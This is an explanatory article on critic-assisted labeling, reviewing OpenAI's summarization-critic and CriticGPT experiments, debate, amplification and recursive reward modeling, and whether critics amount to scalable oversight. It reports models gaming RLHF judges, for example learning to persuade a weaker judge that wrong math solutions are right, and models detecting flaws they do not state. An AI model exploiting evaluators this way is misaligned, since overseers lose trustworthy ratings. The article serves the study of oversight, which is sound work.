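# Is critic-assisted labeling scalable oversight or just better reinforcement learning from human feedback?

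## How critics fit into human feedback, and the two meanings of scalable oversight

Critic-assisted labeling is a method for training AI language models on human ratings. People rate a model's answers, and as they rate they read comments from a second language model, the critic, which writes out what is wrong with each answer. The person still decides the rating. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, ran the two central experiments: one in 2022 on summaries of texts, and one in 2024 on computer code, with a critic named CriticGPT. ("Critic" also has an older meaning in reinforcement learning, a component that estimates future reward. The critics here are a different thing.)

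Critic-assisted labeling grew out of scalable oversight, a research program meant to let humans supervise AI systems doing work no human could judge alone. Researchers disagree about whether critics are an early working part of that program or only reduce errors on work people could already check, which would make them a refinement of existing training methods. Some researchers also suspect that this kind of work mainly makes AI more capable. The disagreement is partly about facts and partly about what "scalable oversight" means.

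### How human ratings train a model

Developers put human ratings to use through a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. In outline:

1. The model receives a question and produces several answers to it.
2. A labeler, a person paid for this work, compares the answers and records which is better.
3. Developers train a separate model, the reward model, to predict how people would rate answers that no labeler has seen.
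4. A reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the original model so that its answers score higher with the reward model.

The reward model usually gives each answer a single score, r. Training adjusts these scores so that the probability of a labeler preferring answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A))). If the scores are equal, this probability is 50%, and if A scores two points higher, it is about 88%.

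*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) explains why developers train a model to stand in for the human rater. Reinforcement learning needs more attempts than people could rate, so the learned model scores most of them. This approach assumes that, for many tasks, judging a result is easier than producing it. Where that holds, people can train a system to do things they could not do themselves.

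Humans take part only at step 2, and every later step treats their ratings as correct. The ratings also carry little information, since a labeler typically spends several minutes on a comparison that yields one bit, as *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) points out. If labelers regularly overlook some kind of mistake, the reward model learns to give high scores to answers that contain it, and step 4 then pushes the model toward such answers. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) describes the likely result as answers that look good to people but contain errors they systematically miss.

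*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) distinguishes two reasons labelers overlook things. They may make simple mistakes because of limited time, attention or care, which the paper classes as a tractable problem. Or the task may be one that people judge badly even with full information and plenty of time, which it classes as a fundamental limit of the method. Much of the argument over critics is about which of these two problems they address.

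Critic-assisted labeling adds a critic between steps 1 and 2. The critic receives the question and an answer and produces a list of comments, each tied to a quoted passage of the answer. The labeler reads the comments along with the answer and then rates as before. Steps 3 and 4 stay the same.

RLHF can also be used to train the critic itself, which is easy to confuse with the RLHF that the critic assists. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT this way in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. The critic produced several critiques of the same code, contractors rated them, a reward model learned to predict the ratings, and the critic trained against the reward model. This process improves the critic, which is supposed to improve the separate RLHF process that trains ChatGPT. OpenAI was only beginning to build such critics into its labeling when it announced CriticGPT in *Finding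 GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024).

### One labeling task, with and without the critic

McAleese and colleagues illustrate their critic with a small programming task, which asks for a Python function that opens the file at a given path but refuses to open anything outside a directory called "/safedir". The task comes from a security experiment that Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) report in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* They gave it to 47 programmers, most of them students, and let about two thirds of them use an AI coding assistant. Of the sample, 12% of those with the assistant wrote a secure function, compared with 29% of those without it. The assistant's code often checked only that the path started with "/safedir". Yet participants with the assistant rated their own answers as more secure, on average, than participants without it rated theirs.

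ChatGPT's answer in the CriticGPT paper has the same weakness in a tidier form. The code first converts the path to an absolute one, which gives the full location from the top of the file system. It then uses Python's "startswith" to test whether the path begins with "/safedir", and raises an error if it does not. A comment in the code describes this as checking whether the file is within the safe directory.

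A labeler who has only the task and this code might start by trying a file inside the directory, which opens. She then tries "/etc/passwd", a system file elsewhere, and gets an error. If she is careful, she also tries "/safedir/../etc/passwd", an old trick for escaping a directory in which the two dots mean "go up one level". The function converts this to the absolute path "/etc/passwd" and refuses again. She gives the code a high rating because it is readable, has comments, and has passed three sensible tests.

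It has two holes. First, "startswith" compares only characters, so a file in a neighboring directory called "/safedir_backup" passes the test because its path also begins with "/safedir". Second, the function doesn't check for symbolic links (symlinks), which are directory entries that point to a file somewhere else. If "/safedir" contains a link to "/etc/passwd", the link's own path passes the test and the function opens the forbidden file. Perry and colleagues rated code on whether it stops both the two-dot trick and symlinks, and on their scale the answer is partially secure at best.

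With CriticGPT, the labeler also sees a comment that quotes the lines with the test, calls the use of "startswith" insecure, and names both routes of attack, symlinks and similarly named directories. She can check the problem herself by creating "/safedir_backup", putting a file in it, and calling the function, which opens the file. That takes a minute or two, and she then lowers her rating.

The comment is useful but incomplete. It recommends another Python function, "commonpath", or a more robust method. "commonpath" compares paths directory by directory, which fixes the problem with similar names, but it does not follow links, so the symlink problem remains unless the programmer resolves links first. A labeler who took the suggestion as a complete fix could overrate the next answer that used it. Critics also report problems that do not exist, known as hallucinated flaws. If CriticGPT had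 claimed that the two-dot trick defeats this code, a labeler who tested the claim would have rejected it, but one who did not would have wrongly lowered the answer's rating.

Suppose a competing answer resolves links and compares directories properly, but is longer and harder to read. An unaided labeler may well prefer the neat one with "startswith". Enough ratings like that train the reward model to favor prefix checks, and ChatGPT learns to write more of them. A labeler who sees the comment prefers the longer answer, so training discourages prefix checks instead. The reward model is trained on the labeler's preference and never receives the comment.

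That last detail separates critic-assisted labeling from self-correction, in which a model reads a critique and rewrites its own answer. Although the same critic could be used for either, McAleese and colleagues distinguish them by purpose, with self-correction meant to improve the answer and oversight meant to make a human better at judging it.

### Amplification, debate and recursive reward modeling

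Researchers proposed giving the human judge an AI assistant before there were critics to test. Saunders and colleagues, who built the summarization critics, trace the idea to three 2018 papers, all of which start from tasks that people cannot judge directly.

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) is concerned with work such as setting economic policy or managing the security of a large computer network. One person cannot do such work, or take in enough of it to tell whether an AI is doing it well. The paper's method, iterated amplification, puts a person in charge of several copies of the current AI. The person breaks a hard question into smaller ones, gives these to the copies, and combines their answers. The AI then trains to reproduce the team's answers. This makes each copy a little better, so the next team can answer harder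 questions, and the cycle repeats. The paper tested this process on five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network, with a hand-written program in the human's place. It therefore left open whether people can break up real work in this way.

In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge, and each trains only to win. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) gives the example of choosing where to go on vacation. One system proposes Alaska, and the other proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. The first objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge could not have listed all these considerations, but can follow each one as it comes up. The proposal depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie in such a contest, which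 the paper calls an empirical claim.

Recursive reward modeling, from a paper by Leike and colleagues, is the closest predecessor of CriticGPT. It is a version of amplification that uses RLHF. People first train an assistant on a task they can judge. The assistant then helps them judge a harder task, which lets them train a stronger system to help with the next task, and the process repeats. The paper's example is an AI that writes fantasy novels. Reading a whole novel for every rating would take too long, so other AIs summarize the plot, check the grammar and describe how the characters develop. Each of these jobs is simpler than writing the novel, and an educated person can check the result. Whether small mistakes by the early assistants grow into larger ones at later stages was left as an important open question.

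CriticGPT fits the first step of recursive reward modeling. People can rate critiques, so RLHF can train a critic that then helps people rate code. McAleese and colleagues describe critique as only this first step and do not know whether it can support further ones. They also note that one round of comments may be much weaker than a debate, in which an opponent can rebut each claim.

### The strict and the broad meaning of "scalable oversight"

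"Scalable oversight" originally referred to cases in which designers know how to evaluate an AI's behavior but find it impractical to do so often. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of an office-cleaning robot that should throw out stray candy wrappers but set aside stray cellphones. People in the office could tell the robot whether they have lost anything, but it cannot keep asking them. The paper suggests an experiment in which a learning system receives its reward in only a random 10% of attempts, to test whether it still learns nearly as fast.

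By 2022 the concern was whether overseers were competent to judge what AI systems do. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines scalable oversight as reliable supervision that stays effective after AI systems reach broadly human-level performance, including when a system knows things its overseers do not or is deliberately misleading them. It cites the 2016 paper for the term, although the office workers in that paper's cleaning-robot example could judge the task themselves, because they knew whose phone it was. The 2022 definition gives the strict meaning of the term, which is correct supervision on tasks that unaided humans cannot judge. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) still uses this meaning, applying the term to accurate training supervision on tasks too complex for people to understand and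 verify directly. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, uses a separate term, "amplified oversight", for working out whether an AI's action is acceptable at all. It treats the expense of doing so for every action as a further problem, for which it proposes cheaper AI judges.

The broad meaning covers any method that helps people judge AI output correctly. McAleese and colleagues explicitly adopt it in their conclusion, which refers to scalable oversight "broadly construed as methods that can help humans to correctly evaluate model output". This wording doesn't require that the humans would have failed on their own. Other authors mix the two meanings. A survey of the field, *AI Alignment* (2023), lists both the cost of frequent evaluation and the difficulty of evaluation under the same term.

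Some of the dispute over critics is about what "scalable oversight" means, so two people could agree on every fact about the safe-directory task and still disagree about whether the critic provided it. In the broad sense, CriticGPT's comment on the code is scalable oversight by definition, since it helped a person rate correctly. In the strict sense, it counts only if the labeler could not have judged the code alone, and that depends on who the labeler is and how much time they have. A security engineer would probably spot the prefix check at a glance, while a labeler who has never heard of symlinks might not find the flaw in an afternoon.

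Bowman and colleagues use this dependence on the person in a research method called sandwiching. Non-experts work with an AI on a task that is beyond them but not beyond experts, and experts check the result only at the end. The non-experts cannot judge the task unaided, but the researchers can still find out who was right. The method relies on the assumption that success here will carry over to tasks where no expert exists.

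Critics of the research program have also objected to the term "scalable oversight." *Safetywashing* (2024) reports the charge that scalable oversight amounts to getting superhuman AI to do what people want, which is too broad to single out safety work, but it lists this charge among "dubious intuitive arguments" on both sides. A forum post, *Quick thoughts on “scalable oversight” / “super-human feedback” research*, draws a more useful distinction. Its author does not want anyone to build AI for work that people cannot competently judge, and so has little use for scalable oversight in the strict sense, but does see a place for AI-assisted judgment as a double check on ordinary tasks. Developers would release a system only if people judged it safe both with and without AI help.

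### Flaws people find alone, confirmable flaws and unconfirmable flaws

We can judge what a critic contributes more easily by looking at the flaws it reports than by arguing over what to call the field. People can find some flaws without help. If ChatGPT's function had skipped the check and opened any file, a labeler would have found the flaw the first time she tested a file outside the directory, and a critic might have saved her a minute.

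A confirmable flaw is one that a person may miss alone but can verify once someone points it out. The "startswith" test is an example. In his workshop talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike bases his case for AI assistance on such flaws, because checking a reported bug is much easier than finding it. He sorts tasks into levels. On level one, people judge reliably by themselves, and plain RLHF is enough. On level two, they judge reliably only with an assistant whose work they can check.

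At level two, a labeler can confirm a flaw that the critic reports, but she cannot confirm that the critic has reported every flaw. An answer deserves a high rating only if it has no serious flaws, so Leike adds the condition that the assistant finds all the bugs. Saunders and colleagues raise a related difficulty: a model may detect a problem with an answer without being able to describe it. The labeler may then miss a flaw that she could easily have confirmed.

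The critic's help with these flaws also counts differently under the two meanings of scalable oversight. If we count only what the labeler would have noticed on her own, she could not judge the code, and the critic enabled her to. But she could have found the flaws with more time and a good reference book, and if we count that, the critic saved her effort.

Unconfirmable flaws are ones that a person cannot verify even after hearing about them. Suppose an AI proposes a plan for dealing with climate change, and a critic objects that the plan rests on a mistaken economic forecast. To check the objection, the labeler would have to settle complex economic questions, which may depend on predictions about the effects of climate change. Saunders and colleagues give this chain of questions as a case where no simpler task may exist for the assistant to do. Because the labeler cannot settle these questions,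 she cannot tell a true objection from a hallucinated one, and her rating does not check the AI's work whether she believes the critic or ignores it.

Whether a labeler can confirm a flaw depends on the labeler and the tools available. Many labelers could not have confirmed the symlink problem without a computer to run the code on. The 2018 proposals try to make more flaws confirmable by adding further rounds of help. Leike discusses a bug that only a complicated test program can demonstrate. The test program may itself contain a bug, so the labeler needs another assistant to check it for mistakes before believing the critic. In a debate, the opponent would have a reason to find those mistakes. CriticGPT comments only once, and no other model responds to its comments.

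## What the summarization and CriticGPT experiments found

RLHF uses labelers' ratings, so the most direct test of a critic is whether its comments make those ratings more accurate. OpenAI's two experiments mostly measured something easier. In 2022, Saunders and colleagues counted the flaws that people found in summaries with and without a critic. In 2024, McAleese and colleagues showed people several critiques of the same code and asked which was best. Both teams also tried to test rating accuracy directly, but they found little or no benefit and reported those results in appendices.

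The summarization experiment's 2022 models predate ChatGPT, and OpenAI built CriticGPT on GPT-4, which later models have far surpassed. The critics' scores are therefore a poor guide to what critics can do in 2026, but the findings about human labelers have probably held up better.

### Finding flaws in summaries

Saunders and colleagues used topic-based summaries, which cover one aspect of a text instead of the whole. In one passage, a quiet king who never seems to give orders takes the narrator adventuring, and at the end the narrator thanks him as "Minecraft Steve". Asked to summarize the setting, a model placed the story in a medieval kingdom. The critique was that the answer should mention that the story is set in a video game, which anyone can confirm by reading to the end.

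The team collected more than 6,000 such questions and summaries on about 2,000 short stories, Wikipedia pages and web articles. Labelers then wrote critiques of summaries, most of which were written by models, and the team trained a model to imitate these critiques. The same model also learned to write summaries, to predict whether a summary had flaws, and to predict whether people would find a critique helpful. The team trained one model on all these tasks because the critic should then be able to recognize any mistake that the summarizer could. The team did not use reinforcement learning, so the critic was unlikely to produce a comment that no labeler would have written.

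In the main experiment, labelers wrote as many critiques of a summary as they could think of. Their instructions were to read only as much of the passage as they needed. Half of them also saw eight critiques from the model, minus duplicates, with the ones it predicted would be most helpful at the top. They could adopt any of these with a click and edit the wording.

Labelers who were shown critiques written by the model found about 50% more flaws. On summaries written by the model, unaided labelers found something to criticize 54% of the time and gave an average rating of 5.6 out of 7. With help they found something 78% of the time, and the average rating fell to 4.9. Most of the critiques they submitted came from the model, and they edited only 15% of the ones they adopted. In an earlier trial, labelers shown eight critiques found 1.31 flaws per summary, up from 0.74 without help, and still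 took about six and a quarter minutes on average.

Many of the extra flaws were minor, and most were about information the summary had left out. Labelers also found more major and critical flaws, but that increase was smaller.

A lower rating is not necessarily more accurate. Labelers who see eight complaints about a summary may accept some that are wrong, in which case a critic that invented problems would also raise the number of flaws they report. To rule this out, the team asked some labelers to write misleading summaries, each with a serious flaw that would take a reader a long time to find, and to record the flaw. Other labelers then reviewed these summaries without knowing about the flaws.

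Unaided reviewers found the planted flaw 27% of the time, and reviewers with the critic found it 45% of the time. Each figure has a standard error of about five percentage points, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The people who had written the misleading summaries judged 71% of the critiques from assisted reviewers to be valid, compared with 73% of those from unaided reviewers, which suggests that the critic did not make reviewers noticeably more gullible.

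This is the best evidence in the 2022 paper that a critic helps people see real flaws, but assisted reviewers still missed more than half of the flaws that someone had planted. The task was also one that people can do without a critic. OpenAI estimated that evaluating a summary takes only about ten minutes, and a reviewer who read the whole passage closely could have found most of these flaws alone. Saunders and colleagues describe the critic, which had learned from the same pool of labelers, as a way to make those labelers more careful.

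### Whether critics keep up as models grow

Critics have to find mistakes that become harder to see as models improve. Saunders and colleagues tested this with five models of increasing capability, each criticizing its own summaries. The share of summaries in which labelers found no flaw rose from under 15% for the weakest model to over 30% for the strongest. The stronger models' flawed summaries were also harder to criticize. Even so, the stronger models more often wrote a helpful critique of their own flawed summaries, so their ability to critique had improved faster than the task had become harder.

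The researchers did not claim that the pattern would continue. It was less clear on four artificial tasks with answers that a program could check, such as adding six-digit numbers. The researchers also thought it might disappear if developers trained both the answering model and the critic with reinforcement learning, which is how OpenAI later trained CriticGPT. In 2022, labelers still rated critiques written by other people as helpful considerably more often than those written by the best model.

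### Flaws a model detects but does not describe

Saunders and colleagues measured how much a model detects but does not describe by comparing three of its abilities: generating answers (G), discriminating between good and bad answers (D), and critiquing answers (C).

The comparison starts with a model that writes two summaries in response to the same question.

- G is the quality of an ordinary summary, with no selection.
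- D is the quality of the summary that the model selects by estimating how likely each one is to contain a flaw.
- C is the quality of the summary that a person selects with the help of critiques. The model writes one critique of each summary, the person judges whether each critique is valid and how serious the flaw is, and the summary with the less serious flaw wins.

One way to score these selections is to measure how often people prefer the selected summary to an ordinary one, with ties counting as half a win. G then scores 50% by definition. With N summaries to choose from, the highest possible score is 1 − 1/(2N), which is 75% for two. In that case the ordinary summary is one of the two, so a perfect selector picks it half the time, which is a tie, and picks a better one the other half, scoring ½ × ½ + ½ × 1.

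If D is higher than C, the model's private estimate contains information about quality that is missing from its critiques. D was higher for topic-based summaries, by about the same amount at every model size. Showing people eight critiques of each summary instead of one raised C, but apparently not to the level of D. Among the artificial tasks, D was higher on logic puzzles, while C was higher on addition and reading comprehension questions. C can be higher because only its procedure includes a reliable check of each critique.

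The model may therefore have detected a serious flaw even when the labeler sees no serious comment. A bigger critic would not have solved this in 2022, since the gap between detecting flaws and commenting on them did not shrink with model size.

However, the gap need not consist of specific flaws the model could have named. Saunders and colleagues suggest that a model might recognize a particular labeler's writing style and guess that this person's summaries tend to be flawed. The guess could be accurate without identifying any specific flaw for a critic to point out.

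McAleese and colleagues returned to the question in 2024 and found the opposite pattern in some cases. They trained models to predict whether code contained a planted bug. In the 10% of cases where the largest of these models was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the bug about 54% of the time. A model's yes-or-no estimate therefore doesn't capture everything it can detect. The team left measuring this gap to future work.

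### Why CriticGPT trained on inserted bugs

CriticGPT learned from human ratings of its critiques, but a labeler who overlooks a bug in the code will not notice when a critique overlooks it too. She may also be unable to check an obscure claim, and may rate critiques on their style instead. Many of ChatGPT's answers contained no serious bug, so critiques of them taught CriticGPT little.

The team therefore paid contractors to insert bugs. One contractor received a correct Python function that makes a list of n separate empty lists. She altered it to create a single empty list and refer to it n times, so a change to one list changes them all. She then wrote an explanation of the bug, as if she had caught it in a code review. To keep the bugs subtle, contractors had to check that an existing critic missed each one in at least one of three attempts, although the team did not enforce this strictly.

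The same contractor then compared four critiques of the altered code, three from models and one made from her own explanation. She rated each from 1 to 7 on several qualities, including whether it mentioned the inserted bug, missed any other severe problem, or contained a trivial complaint (a "nitpick") or a hallucinated flaw. She also gave each an overall rating. Training then followed the usual RLHF procedure, with an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusting the critic in small steps to raise the overall rating that the reward model predicted.

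Contractors often disagreed about which critique of ordinary low-rated code was better, but they agreed more when they had a description of a specific bug. Critics trained without inserted bugs did much worse, although the team measured this only with an automated test in which GPT-4 imitated the human raters.

Bugs that people insert differ from the mistakes language models make, so McAleese and colleagues tested CriticGPT on two kinds of bugs. The inserted bugs were harder to find and more severe, but artificial. The "naturally occurring" bugs were ones that ChatGPT had produced and that an earlier labeler had caught while rating its answers. This second set is more realistic, but it leaves out every bug that the earlier labelers missed, which are the ones labelers most need a critic to find.

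Before the team added a search step, training on inserted bugs had also taught CriticGPT to leave out many types of error that were rare among those bugs. On naturally occurring bugs, its critiques could be less complete than those of ordinary ChatGPT.

### Trading completeness against false claims

A critique that makes more claims is more likely to mention any given bug, and also more likely to contain a false claim. McAleese and colleagues controlled this balance with a procedure they call Force Sampling Beam Search, which they apply after training. It builds several critiques piece by piece and chooses the one with the highest value of

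score = reward model score + length modifier × number of highlighted passages.

A highlighted passage is a piece of code that the critique quotes and comments on. The length modifier is a number the developers choose. Suppose one critique has two comments and a reward model score of 3.0, while another has four comments and a score of 2.4. The short critique has the higher total with a length modifier of 0.1, at 3.2 to 2.8, but the long one has the higher total with a modifier of 0.5, at 4.4 to 4.0.

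The search works in four rounds. In the first, the program forces the critic to begin a highlight, generates four continuations, and keeps the two that the reward model scores highest. In each later round, it makes the critic begin another highlight in both critiques and generates four continuations of each. This produces 4 + 3 × 8 = 28 critiques, from which the formula selects one. The settings that the team tried produced between two and five highlights on average, and the standard version of CriticGPT had four.

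Developers can make the critic more or less aggressive without retraining it. These experiments did not show which setting produces the best ratings. McAleese and colleagues say that finding the right balance would require collecting a separate set of labels and training a separate model for each setting.

### What labelers gained from CriticGPT

The human critics in these tests came from the pool of contractors who trained ChatGPT. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python and took a median of about 50 minutes to review each piece of code. They could run the code and consult reference manuals. They put much more effort into each review than the reviewers in 2022, who spent six minutes on a summary.

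CriticGPT still did better. On inserted bugs, contractors who did not know the source of each critique preferred the model's critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time. CriticGPT also caught many more of the inserted bugs than people did, and so did ordinary ChatGPT with a suitable prompt. The advantage was smaller on naturally occurring bugs:

| Comparison on naturally occurring bugs | How often contractors preferred the first | 69% confidence interval |
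|---|---|---|
| CriticGPT over an unaided person | 62.8% | 60.5–65.1% |
| A person with CriticGPT over an unaided person | 60.4% | 58.0–62.8% |
| CriticGPT over ChatGPT | 62.7% | 59.6–65.8% |

The best-known claim about CriticGPT comes from the middle row. OpenAI announced that people with its help "outperform those without help 60% of the time". Here, "outperform" means that a second contractor preferred the assisted person's critique, so the result does not establish that assisted people rated ChatGPT's answers more accurately. Contractors preferred assisted critiques to unaided ones by a margin no wider than that by which they preferred CriticGPT's own critiques to unaided ones.

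The human contractors filtered out some of CriticGPT's false claims. They started from a critique written by CriticGPT and often kept its comments unchanged or deleted them, but less often added their own. Their critiques were about as complete as CriticGPT's and much more complete than those of people working alone. They contained fewer hallucinated flaws and nitpicks than CriticGPT's, but more than the critiques people wrote by themselves, so some false claims got past the reviewers. At the same level of completeness, the teams made fewer false claims than CriticGPT alone did at any setting of the search.

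McAleese and colleagues read the human critiques to see why people had done worse than the models, and they give three reasons in order of importance. People made fewer comments, and they often lacked specific knowledge, for instance of a particular Python library. Some of the inserted bugs were also hard to find. The researchers based this ranking on their reading and did not measure it. The ranking matters for the dispute about critics because closer reviewing might correct the first problem and a reviewer with the relevant expertise might correct the second, while only the third comes close to a task that people cannot judge.

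The CriticGPT experiments covered only short pieces of code with bugs that a comment can point to in one place. They did not include programs that span several files or bugs that arise from an interaction between distant lines.

### The errors in "flawless" training data

McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on ordinary ChatGPT training data that a labeler had rated as flawless. Most of these tasks did not involve code, so they tested whether the critic's skill carried over beyond code. Whenever the critic reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the contractor decided the critique had found a problem serious enough to lower the answer's rating substantially. In a separate check without critiques, a second contractor rated answers labeled flawless that poorly 6% of the time.

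The 24% and 6% figures refer to different groups of answers, so they do not show that the critic made people four times as good at finding missed errors. The 24% covers only answers that the critic had flagged. The 6% comes from a second rating, without the critic, of answers first rated flawless, whether flagged or not. The comparison depends on how often the critic flagged an answer, which McAleese and colleagues do not report. If it flagged half, it would have led to a lower rating for 12% of all answers. If it flagged a quarter, the figure would be 6%, the same as for the second rating.

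Some of the flagged answers were presumably worse than average, and an unaided second reader might also have marked many of them down. A fair comparison would give the flagged answers to two groups of contractors and show the critique to only one. The difference between the two groups' ratings would show what the critique contributed beyond selecting suspicious answers.

There was also no independent record of which answers were flawed. A contractor who reads a confident description of a problem may lower the rating even if the problem is imaginary, and the 24% would include such cases. The planted flaws in the 2022 experiment guarded against this, but this experiment had no such safeguard. The result does support a more modest use of critics, choosing which answers deserve a second look. When the team prioritized answers whose critiques the reward model scored highly, contractors found real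 problems more often and hallucinated ones less often.

### Direct tests of rating accuracy

Before settling on counting flaws, Saunders and colleagues tried the test closest to RLHF. They asked labelers which of two summaries was better, with and without critiques, and treated the combined judgment of five unaided labelers as the correct answer. Human-written critiques improved accuracy by a statistically significant amount. Model-written critiques produced small improvements that could have been due to chance, though labelers worked faster. A clear result would have required far more labeling, so the team abandoned the experiment and described it only briefly in an appendix.

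The test may have understated the benefit. If all five unaided labelers miss a flaw, but a critic shows it to an assisted labeler and she changes her answer, the test counts her new answer as wrong.

McAleese and colleagues avoided this problem by using programming competition tasks, where automated tests determine whether a solution works. They had ChatGPT attempt hard problems repeatedly until they had pairs of one working and one failing solution. Contractors had 20 minutes to pick the one that worked, without running the code. Seeing one critique of each solution did not help them significantly. Their accuracy fell steeply as the problems became harder, so they had plenty of room to improve.

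The team attributes the negative result to the critics' own failure to find the bugs. Producing a working solution to such hard problems had taken many attempts, but each critique came from a single attempt. The critic was also an early version without the search procedure. The result may therefore reflect the limits of 2024 critics more than the limits of critique in general.

Later work with AI judges supports this explanation. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had a weaker language model judge a stronger model's solutions to competition programming tasks and visual logic puzzles, again with correct answers available. In some runs the judge also read a critic's arguments, and in others it read only the stronger model's defense of its own solution. The critic clearly improved the judge's verdicts in three of five pairings of models, mainly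 because the judge accepted fewer wrong solutions, and made no difference in the other two. According to Elasky and colleagues, the critic helped when it could tell right solutions from wrong ones better than the judge could, and when the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just repeating them. Nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's opening comment, and further rounds of argument added little.

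Five pairings is a small sample, and on programming tasks the critic helped in only one of three. A language model may also respond to a critique differently than a person would. But a critic that finds no more bugs than its judge can't help it, and this matches what the 2024 team thought had gone wrong.

### The missing training experiment

The purpose of better labels is to train a better model, so the decisive experiment would train one model on ratings from labelers with a critic and an otherwise identical one on ratings from unaided labelers, then compare the two. Neither OpenAI paper includes this experiment. Saunders and colleagues listed training on assisted ratings as a possible next step. McAleese and colleagues call the comparison the ideal evaluation, explain that it was too expensive, and assume instead that labelers who catch more bugs will produce a better model.

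The assumption is reasonable, but it could fail in two ways. First, the benefit could be small if most of the errors that critics prevent are random. If different labelers overlook different bugs, a reward model can average out these errors given enough ratings, and critics would mainly reduce the number of ratings that developers need. But if labelers all tend to overlook the same kind of bug, as with the prefix check in the safe-directory task, more ratings do not help, and a critic could change what the model learns. Neither experiment separated random errors from shared ones.

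Critics could also do harm. McAleese and colleagues warn that a critic may remove some human biases but introduce new ones. If labelers rely on the same critic, they will tend to make the same mistakes, and training will exploit those mistakes more easily than scattered ones.

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) show how AI help can have this effect in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, which collected judgments from 416 people on nearly 4,000 questions related to AI oversight. The AI gave them suggested answers or partly completed subtasks, not critiques. Groups of three unaided raters were right 62.5% of the time, and the two kinds of help changed this only slightly, to 61.7% and 64.5%. But on the questions that the AI model got wrong, the raters' accuracy fell from about 36% without help to between 20% and 22% with it. The study did not establish that the help caused the drop.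 Still, the labels made with help shared many more of the model's errors, even though their overall accuracy was nearly the same. Critiques should make this less likely because they give labelers reasons to doubt an answer, but a labeler might assume that an answer is sound if the critic finds no problems with it.

No study appears to have run the missing experiment with human labelers, but several have tested parts of it. There is good evidence in at least one case that better labels produce a better model. Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, found that at least 27% of the test answers in a widely used set of medical calculation problems were probably wrong or impossible to compute. They trained one model on the original answers and another on answers recalculated by AI agents. The second model scored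 13.5 percentage points higher on cases physicians had worked out themselves. However, AI systems alone produced the improved labels, and the original labels were unusually bad.

Other studies have compared models trained on different mixtures of human and AI judgment. In *RLTHF* (2025), an AI labeled pairs of answers, and people labeled only the 6–7% of cases where their help seemed most useful. Models trained on the result did better than models trained on data labeled entirely by people. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) compared two chat assistants, one trained on high-quality human labels and the other on labels that a model had generated without supervision. The two scored about the same on average, but the one trained on human labels was better at math and code. Some developers can evidently afford such comparisons now. Neither study had people rate answers after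 reading critiques.

The closest match is a Google DeepMind study that used a language model in place of the labeler. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on competition-style math problems, using a weaker model's verdicts as the reward. The weaker model read only the solution in one version and also read a short critique in the other. The critique's author earned a reward when the weaker model rejected the solution. The researchers had the correct answers but used them only to measure the results.

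The model's accuracy peaked at 74.7% with the critic and 72.6% without it. The model reached 77.3% when trained on the correct answers themselves, so the critic closed a little under half of the gap. The critic made a larger difference later in training. Accuracy stayed near its peak with the critic, but without it the model learned to persuade the judge that wrong solutions were right, and its accuracy declined.

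That is encouraging for critic-assisted training, but unlike CriticGPT, the critic was the same model that solved the problems, and it kept learning as the solutions changed. In some preliminary runs, Kenton and colleagues also tried a fixed critic, which is closer to giving labelers a finished CriticGPT. Those runs did no better than training without a critic, and some did worse.

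## The case that critics are an early form of scalable oversight

OpenAI's critic models helped people find more flaws, but mostly in work that a careful reviewer could have judged alone. Researchers who regard critics as scalable oversight can accept this because their argument depends on repeating a cycle in which a critic helps a person judge better, that person's judgments train a better critic, and the two move on to harder work.

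Many of these researchers also designed the methods. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's alignment team when it built the summarization critics, is an author of both critic papers and of the 2018 paper on recursive reward modeling. In his 2024 talk *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, he describes critics as one of the simplest oversight techniques to try. He argues that judging work is easier than producing it, and that an AI assistant makes judging easier. He adds that the assistant's own task is easier still, so people can judge the assistant too.

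### The argument as an induction

Leike and colleagues hoped to argue that every AI assistant in a series does what people intend, using reasoning similar to a proof by induction. Such a proof shows that a statement holds for the number one, and that whenever it holds for one number, it holds for the next.

Applied to critics, the argument starts with an unaided labeler who rates critiques of easy work. Her ratings train the first critic. With that critic's help she can judge harder work, including critiques of it, so her new ratings can train a second critic. With the second critic she can judge work that is harder still. Her ratings stay correct at every level if five premises hold:

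1. Starting point: on some easy tasks, unaided people can tell good critiques from bad ones.
2. Easy checking: at every level, confirming a flaw is easier than finding it.
3. Surpassing the teacher: a critic trained on confirmed flaws finds flaws that its human judge would have missed, and it finds all the serious ones.
4. Reaching the next level: a judge with the current critic can correctly rate critiques of somewhat harder work.
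5. Bounded errors: mistakes at one level do not cause larger mistakes at the next.

RLHF also assumes that answers are easier to check than to produce. Leike and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption can fail, for example when the answer is a bare yes or no, which may be as hard to judge as to produce. They add that the assumption holds again if the user also asks for an explanation.

In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), Leike gives everyday evidence that checking work is easier than doing it. Spectators can tell who is winning a match they could not play in, and shoppers can compare smartphones they could not build. A paper for NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, typically takes more than 1,000 hours to write and about 12 to review, yet separate committees agree on whether to accept it 77% of the time.

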